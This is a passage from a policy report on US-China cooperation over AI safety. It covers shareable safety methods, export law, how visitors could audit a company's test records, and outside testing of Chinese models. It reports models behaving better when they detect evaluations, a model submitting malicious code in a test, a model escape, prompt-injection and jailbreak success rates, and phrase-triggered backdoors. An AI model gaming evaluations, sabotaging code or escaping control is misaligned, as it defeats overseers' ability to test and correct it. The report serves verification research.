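An AI exchange also has a difficulty that the warhead exchange did not, because private companies own most of the leading American models, whereas governments owned the warheads. An American official could promise to describe how the government tests a model, but would probably need a company's consent to show a Chinese visitor the company's own tests.

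### Unofficial visits

While the governments were not talking, researchers and former officials kept up some contact. Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, describes its setting as "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He adds that the political relationship has consistently held the dialogue back, even though it is separate from government talks.

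The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help to design weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders could verify. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, organised an unofficial trip on loss of control, the danger that people might become unable to correct or stop an AI system.

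The scientists' statements show that leading researchers in both countries worry about some of the same dangers, which makes it harder for politicians to dismiss those dangers as the other country's propaganda. But a red line is an aim, and developers still need a test that shows when a model is about to cross it. The September agreement contains no red lines, and there is no good evidence that these meetings led a company in either country to change how it tests its models.

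The unofficial meetings may have had more influence through the people who attend them. Three weeks before the Washington summit, Xiao (2026), whose university takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argued for practical cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She and other Chinese scholars had already called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments could have thought of that themselves, so the timing is weak evidence of influence.

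### Diplomacy, with very little engineering

Official contact between the two governments on AI since 2024 has been almost entirely diplomatic. The main technical item is Bessent's promise to exchange methods for testing models before release, and no account of such an exchange has appeared.

The governments' statements on these meetings do not mention an official visit to an AI company in either country, though one may have taken place. The 1973 railway agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union led to visits much faster. American track engineers were riding around a Soviet test track about a year after the signing.

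Technical visits are harder for AI than they were for railways. American AI companies suspect Chinese developers of copying their models, and some Americans openly value the talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued in July 2026 that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such arguments give Chinese officials a reason to keep American engineers out of Chinese companies, just as Soviet officials kept visitors away from their trouble spots.

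Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could appoint the specialists there without settling any of their larger disagreements about AI.

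## Which AI safety methods could be shared without strengthening a rival

If the American and Chinese presidents do appoint specialists, somebody will have to decide what those specialists may tell one another. Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire:

1. It may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, through a capability externality.
2. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment the rival picks up along the way.
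3. It may expose other secrets. Researchers who estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a power grid have to know where the grid is weak.
4. It may give the partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software the two sides wrote together.

Research that a country does alone can still advance capabilities everywhere, and that risk may be a reason not to do the research at all. The other three risks come from having a partner.

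### Why verification and protocols come out best

Bucknall and colleagues apply this list to four areas of research, and judge verification and shared protocols easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification methods are good candidates for sharing because they confirm claims that somebody has already made. An outsider investigating what data a company used to train a model may uncover secrets, but checking whether the company used one particular dataset requires only a yes or a no. Similarly, a method that confirms how much computing power a training run used does little to help anyone train a better model.

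Some verification methods would reveal more. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its security works, and engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to build a checking device into it. A partner could also plant a flaw in the method and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule for when a company must delay a release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so engineers can agree on them without access to each other's models. The usual obstacle is political, because governments and companies push for standards that favour their own industry. But both countries already have material to build on, since several frontier developers have published safety frameworks and 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments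 in 2024.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs large safety experiments can also train a model for cyberattacks. Software for running tests is much safer to share, and government safety institutes have already used British and Singaporean testing tools in a joint exercise.

The main problem with sharing evaluations is elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers use this prompt to find out what a model can do, and some developers have built it into their products.

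These grades are judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to weigh the benefits. A method can therefore get a good grade because it achieves very little. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is nearly harmless, but it would not stop a model from escaping a test. Each area also covers very different things, as test software and computing clusters show, so comparing individual methods is more useful.

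### Seven methods compared

| Method | Already public | Tacit part | What a visit would add | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Databases drawn from news articles, some company disclosures | Noticing which odd events matter | Watching staff sort real cases | Little, unless a report explains a new attack |
| Risk-management procedures | Companies' safety frameworks, government guides | Judging a close case | Seeing who can stop a release | Very little |
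| General evaluation methods | Test software, many sets of questions | Eliciting a model's best work, spotting false scores | Running one test side by side | Ways to make any model perform better |
| Biological and cyber tests | Summaries of results | Knowing which tasks are truly hard for an attacker | Agreement on what score is alarming | Practice material for attacks |
| Safeguards against misuse | Research on filters and jailbreaks | Blocking attackers without blocking honest users | Seeing how staff respond to a new jailbreak | Little capability, but clues for evading the safeguard |
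| Training that shapes behaviour | The basic methods | Choosing the data, the human raters and the settings | Work alongside the training team | A great deal |
| Security of model weights | General security standards | Keeping to the rules every day | Seeing whether staff follow them | Little capability, but clues for stealing the weights |

Incident reports and risk procedures are the easiest to share, but engineers can't learn everything they need from documents. An engineer can learn from a form to record the date, the model and the damage, but not that a strange network request from a test model is worth reporting.

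Procedures are often "if-then commitments". For example, a company may commit that if a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it will not release the model until its filters pass a certain test. RAND points out that an American standards agency and a Chinese industry alliance have each written a framework for managing AI risk, so specialists could simply compare the two. Visitors to a company would learn more by asking when it last delayed a release, who made the decision and what the sales department thought of it.

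It helps to separate a general evaluation's test from its elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 programming problems when a tester just asks, and 60 when the tester gives it tools and lets it check its work. Safety staff need the higher figure because a criminal might find the same techniques, but a rival who learns them can use them to improve its products. The two sides could more safely discuss how to tell whether a test is sound. One common fault is that a model has already seen the questions during training, which inflates its score. Another is marking errors, which OpenAI found when it tested Anthropic's models.

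Sharing a test of hacking skill helps a rival more, because if a program automatically checks whether a model has broken into a practice network, the rival can let its own model try thousands of times and reward each success. Tests for biological danger have a similar problem, since a question about the hardest step in making a pathogen identifies that step for the reader. The two sides could instead keep their questions secret and compare the kinds of task they use and the scores they consider alarming. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure systems that can run a test without revealing its questions.

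A misuse filter is usually a program separate from the model, so sharing its design won't make a rival's model more capable. But attackers would like to know what the filter misses, so the host should describe the method without sharing the details. A government could also use a filter to suppress political speech, though China already filters chatbots for forbidden content, so American help would add little to its ability to do this.

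Training methods are the hardest to share safely. RAND observes that training on human ratings can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as a respect for freedom. Even research meant only to explain how models work has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, and these are especially valuable to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. A visitor would mainly gain unpublished know-how, which is what would most likely improve a rival's products.

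Sharing security methods is awkward for a different reason, since the rival may be the one trying to steal the model weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying the approach to encryption, where countries agree on common standards but build their own secure systems. Engineers could write a standard for protecting weights without revealing their own defences.

### Is there a PAL for AI?

People who want rivals to cooperate on AI safety sometimes look for an equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL), or "a PAL for AI". Like the early PALs, it would have to be simple, separable from the technology it protects, and wanted by both sides.

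A few precautions could be shared while barely strengthening a rival. One is to require a second employee's approval before anyone copies a model's weights. Any engineer can understand this rule, and it reveals nothing about the model. Both governments say they want to keep dangerous models away from criminals, though an intelligence agency that hopes to steal a rival's weights may be less willing to share the rule. It is also no use to a company that publishes its weights, as most Chinese developers do.

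Another method that could be shared is running the most dangerous tests on computers with no connection to the outside world. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 already showed why this matters, so a foreign delegation would not need to explain it. But some tests require a connection, and then engineers have to anticipate every route by which a model might get out. That takes experience, which is much harder to share than a simple rule.

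Sharing a misuse filter also seems unlikely to strengthen a rival, as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Anybody who has the weights can run the model without the filter, much as a thief could bypass an early lock with a wire. Developers can train the model itself to refuse, but people who download the weights can train the refusals away. Brookings describes the safety of open models as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from cooperation.

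Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be the best candidate for open models. A model trained without detailed accounts of how to make a pathogen is harder to adapt for weapons advice than one that has only been trained to refuse. The idea is simple, and China and the United States would both gain if it kept terrorists from getting such help. A detailed list of what to leave out is more sensitive, because it would show anyone trying to build a weapon what to read. The method fails if a model can look the material up or if somebody adds it later.

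None of this deals with a model that misbehaves while an authorised person is using it. A nuclear weapon does not pursue goals, so its lock only has to control people. To keep an AI system from misbehaving, developers have to train and monitor it. Monitoring systems can be separate from the model, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test them together at less risk than testing the models themselves, though monitoring is far from simple. "A PAL for AI" fairly describes some precautions against theft, misuse and escape, but it is misleading for AI safety as a whole.

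### Procedures only, or technical help too?

In early 2025, RAND advised limiting exchanges to procedures and incident reporting, but it conceded that even these could have the "seatbelts and brakes" effect.

Brookings went further in July 2026, proposing that government specialists compare how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures in critical infrastructure, and how they reduce those dangers. The specialists would not bargain, and each country would adopt only what it found useful. Brookings would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda and not use the talks to press China to give up open models.

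Access to American models had already caused friction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company shared the model with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

According to Brookings, former American official Chris McGuire wants more ambitious agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls, so wanting to keep China behind does not rule out safety talks.

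Xiao thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, at least to preventing misuse. She proposes a joint technical working group that would regularly discuss testing, incident reports and responsible release. Researchers could meet online or in third countries, and would need to know that attending would not make later travel harder. She also advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The American chip restrictions that came just before the Shenzhen meeting went against that advice.

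Scientists have found it easier to agree on research topics. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, helped write a common list of priorities around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The list covers the safety of open models, reporting of serious cyber incidents and tests for loss of control. The contributors considered research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The list is only modest evidence that companies would share their methods, because agreeing that a problem needs work is easier than giving a competitor the solution.

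The hardest objection to any exchange is that reliability is a capability, because an army is more likely to use an AI system that does what its officers intend. RAND worries that a somewhat safer system could still fail and start a crisis. On this view, the United States should not help China fix even obvious faults, because those faults limit China's military use of AI.

That is a serious argument against sharing training methods, but a much weaker one against sharing a warning about a break-in or a rule for handling weights, which would do little to make a weapon more effective. The argument also leaves out what the leading country might gain. Xiao writes that an open Chinese model helped contain the escape at Hugging Face, so a rival's technology can be useful in an American emergency.

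RAND's distinction between technical and non-technical subjects is too rough. Explaining how to disconnect a test computer is technical but reveals almost nothing, while an incident report may contain complete instructions for an attack. A better criterion is whether an item would help the recipient build a stronger model or break into somebody's computers. By that standard, the two sides could discuss the categories and thresholds used in biological and cyber tests but generally could not share the questions.

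### What export law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence before anyone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person whose country is subject to the control. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats the code as exported to China. The rule does not apply when the recipient is an American citizen, a permanent resident or one of certain protected people, such as refugees.

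Much of what a safety delegation would discuss falls outside these rules. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the rules' scope, excludes published information, the results of fundamental research and certain work on technical standards. Scientists can therefore discuss a published safety framework freely. The State Department rule applied to the rocket reviewers was stricter, because it could cover an expert's help even when the facts were public. Americans must also avoid supporting foreign missile programmes or weapons of mass destruction, so a conversation about biological tests needs particular care.

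A tour is less risky than a working session. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that neither briefly seeing an item nor merely having possible access to it is necessarily a release. Walking a visitor past a rack of computers is therefore probably safe, but letting them work directly with a model's weights probably is not if the technology is controlled.

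It is less clear whether using a model through an API counts as an export. For years BIS had advised companies that remote use of software did not. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and one of its customers sued the government.

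The order lasted less than three weeks. DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted it after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. The withdrawal also covered foreign staff and visitors in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the government did not give up its claim that access can be an export. The legal basis for that claim is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, because a user never sees the weights or the source code. A company planning an exchange still has to allow for another such letter.

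Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that in November the government removed the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government had never enforced the rule that created the category. Also in November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The requirement would make a shared research cluster difficult to arrange, but it does not restrict conversations about safety procedures.

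In October 2026 China proposed its own export limits, covering 23 AI technologies, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters. It would not cover access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company could more easily let American specialists test such a model remotely than show them how it built the model.

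## How visitors could check what an AI company shows them

Visitors to an AI company would find little to look at, even with every export licence in order. A railway delegation could watch a crane lift out the track, but an AI model is a file of numbers on computers that may be hundreds of miles away. Visitors would also learn little from seeing the office about how carefully staff test the model.

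A tour of the data centre would not help much, because visitors counting racks would miss research that uses only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips.

The host also chooses which model visitors see, as General Vuillemin's German hosts chose which aircraft he saw in 1938. An AI company could demonstrate a more cautious version than the one customers use, or change the version after the visitors leave. Its strongest models may not have been released.

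Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in October that they attacked less often, but that their output more often described the scenario as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models detecting the test. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, also recorded more signs that the model detected evaluations. Visitors can disguise a test as ordinary customer work, but they can't be sure that the disguise will work.

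### Three days at an AI company

Suppose six specialists visit a company that claims it ran every test its safety framework requires before releasing its current model, and that no result was bad enough to delay the release. The two sides agree on the agenda weeks ahead, as Becker advised after his railway tour, but the visitors do not share their test questions or their choice of staff.

The visitors spend the first morning reading. They need the internal version of the safety framework, a list of every safety test on the model, the minutes of the meeting that approved its release, and the log of incidents since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of access for professional auditors. It suggests that only part of the team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Two of the six visitors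 might read the results of the biological tests and tell the others only whether the results match the company's summary.

In the afternoon the visitors interview people they pick from the staff list, including an engineer who ran the tests, a manager who can stop a release, somebody from sales and whoever answers alarms at night. They ask each person separately about the last test that went badly. People who were there should roughly agree on what happened and who decided what to do, and the company would struggle to coach them all for questions it hasn't seen.

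On the second day, the visitors run evaluations on the host's computers. They first repeat two tests whose results the company has published, to make sure the model is set up properly, and then run their own. Meanwhile, a colleague elsewhere sends the same prompts to the company's public service, with the host's permission but from accounts it can't identify. A model's answers vary, so one odd reply means little. But if the model in the room refuses 95% of 200 dangerous requests and the public one refuses 70%, the gap is too large to be chance, and the visitors should ask what differs between the two.

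The host can let the visitors take home scores and notes but no transcripts, to stop them from training their own model on the answers. The signal filter at Semipalatinsk in 1988 was a similar precaution. The host may have copies of any questions that have been on its computers, so the visitors should not rely on those questions again.

The company can withhold the model's weights, the training code, customers' names and the questions in the biological tests without spoiling the check. But the check fails if the company removes bad results from the records or decides whom the visitors may interview. The company can also withhold unreleased models if the check covers only one released product, but not if it claims that all its work is safe, since a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use of models.

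### How many records to draw

On the third day the visitors check the test records for tampering. The host gives them a numbered list of all the records, and the visitors then draw numbers at random to choose which ones to inspect. If the host knew the numbers beforehand, it would need to tamper with only those records.

Suppose the host has altered a share f of the records. Each record drawn then has a chance of 1 − f of being genuine, and all k records in the sample are genuine with a chance of (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one altered record is therefore:

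1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the records are altered, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one altered record. If only 1% are altered, the visitors need 299 records for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, they need about 3 divided by the fraction of records altered.

At 20 minutes a record, four readers could finish 59 records in about five hours, but 299 would take them 25 hours, which is more than the visit allows. The formula assumes a very long list, and a short one needs fewer draws. If four of 400 records were altered, 211 draws would be enough.

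To hide one disastrous result, however, a company needs to alter only one record. A sample of 59 from a list of 400 has about a 15% chance of including that record. The visitors should therefore also read every record from the weeks just before the release, when a bad result would have been most inconvenient.

The visitors also have to recognise an altered record when they see one. If 5% of the records are altered and the visitors notice only half of the alterations they see, their chance of catching at least one in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to about 78%. They would need to check 119 records to get back to 95%. A skilled forger could reduce the chance much further, for example by changing a score together with the answers behind it.

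The formula doesn't help with records that the host has left off the list, since nobody can draw them. Omission is also the easier deception, and the Soviet delegation at Vienna in 1986 relied on it. The best remedy is a second list kept independently of the safety staff, such as the log of jobs run on the company's computers. The visitors can draw jobs from the log and ask for the matching test records. To hide a test, the host would then have to falsify both lists consistently.

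### Which checks exist and which are proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the top level, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The hypothetical visit would fall well short of the top level. Even a sound audit can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring between the deeper reviews.

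A cryptographic commitment would help visitors confirm which model they are testing. When the company releases a model, it publishes the model file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The visitors later compute the fingerprint of the file they are given and compare it with the published one. A match proves that the file is the one the company named, but not that customers' questions go to that file, and the fingerprint doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model.

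Hardware attestation could partly help visitors check what software an AI company is running. The maker of a chip builds a secret key into it, and the chip uses the key to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Visitors can check the signature without seeing the software. They still have to trust the chip's maker, which is awkward for a Chinese delegation if the maker is American. They must also make sure that the company isn't serving customers from chips they haven't checked.

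Visitors could interview staff without any new technology, but the staff would need protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at a facility. Scher proposes the same right for interviews with AI researchers as part of an agreement to halt the most dangerous research, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing the interview. The official might prevent bullying, but could also keep the researcher quiet. He also suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company hosting a friendly visit could make the smaller promise not to ask who told the visitors what. An engineer who reveals a safety failure to a rival country's delegation may still risk prosecution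 at home.

| Method | What it could confirm | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit at level 1 | Claims about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company | Matches the best current practice |
| Audit at level 2 | Practice across the company, with less reliance on its word | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| Audit at levels 3 and 4 | At level 4, that the company has not seriously deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |
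| Fingerprint of a model | That a file is the one the company named earlier | Standard in software, but proposed for checks between rivals |
| Hardware attestation | What software a chip has loaded | Available in some commercial chips, but proposed for checks between rivals |
| Protected interviews | What staff know and the records leave out | In use for chemical weapons, proposed for AI |
| Inspectors based at the company | Daily practice | In use at American nuclear plants since 1978, proposed for AI |

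Scher lists 28 mechanisms and concedes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. One of the more promising for a visit is to have an AI system read the company's code and report only whether the code breaks an agreed rule, so that no foreign inspector sees it. But the visitors would then have to trust the AI reviewer and make sure the company had given it the right code.

Interest in verification extends beyond Western researchers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. The report's leaders came from Beijing and Cambridge, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. It examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification than on setting up institutions. The report does not represent the position of any government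 or company, so it is only a sign of interest.

### Testing Chinese models without a visit

American officials can already test many Chinese models without an invitation, because the developers publish the weights. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. By November 2026, the center had been given a new name that included "Super Intelligence."

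For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, so nobody at Z.ai could swap the model or see the questions. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published results to rule out a faulty installation.

An earlier test of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed the value of independent questions. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months before, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that were not public. On a well-known public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored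 44% and 78%.

CAISI combines such results with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

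The safety results are less favorable to the Chinese developers, though they vary. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in the material it was working with, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). GLM-5.2 did much better, as no publicly known attack of this kind succeeded against it, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a web browser's software.

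Its successor, GLM-5.3, also has weak safeguards, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated attacks, simple tricks got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic published the study and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude needs an independent check.

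Testers have less freedom when they don't have the weights. In July 2026, British and American officials tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the officials to a selection of tests. Their overall score for the model's hacking ability is uncertain because it rests on one set of 41 tasks. In a separate exercise, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

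### Objections, and what outside tests miss

No official Chinese reply to these test results is known. The Chinese government's complaints in July 2026 were about distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of smearing Chinese companies and practising "AI hegemony". The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the technique was widespread in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

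A Chinese developer could still reasonably object to the tester. The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

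Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had lost two leaders within months and had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. In 2025 it had published a "CCP alignment score" for an earlier Kimi model. Khanna also cited reports that officials had blocked some of CAISI's assessments. If those reports are right, the public can't see which assessments are missing, just as visitors can't see what a host has left out.

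Even an impartial tester can overlook a hidden fault in a model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. For example, a model might write sound code until a particular phrase appears in its instructions, and testers would have to guess that phrase to find the fault.

Testers also can't learn much about a company by downloading its model. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service and warned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. Testers can't learn from the weights how well the company protects its unreleased models or who can stop a release. The method also works in only one direction for the most capable models. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so Chinese testers would need the companies' permission to do the same.

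Z.ai published no test results for GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI could not tell from the weights alone whether the company had never tested the safeguards or had found the same weaknesses CAISI did and released the model anyway. Visitors could ask the engineers which it was, and then ask to see the test records.
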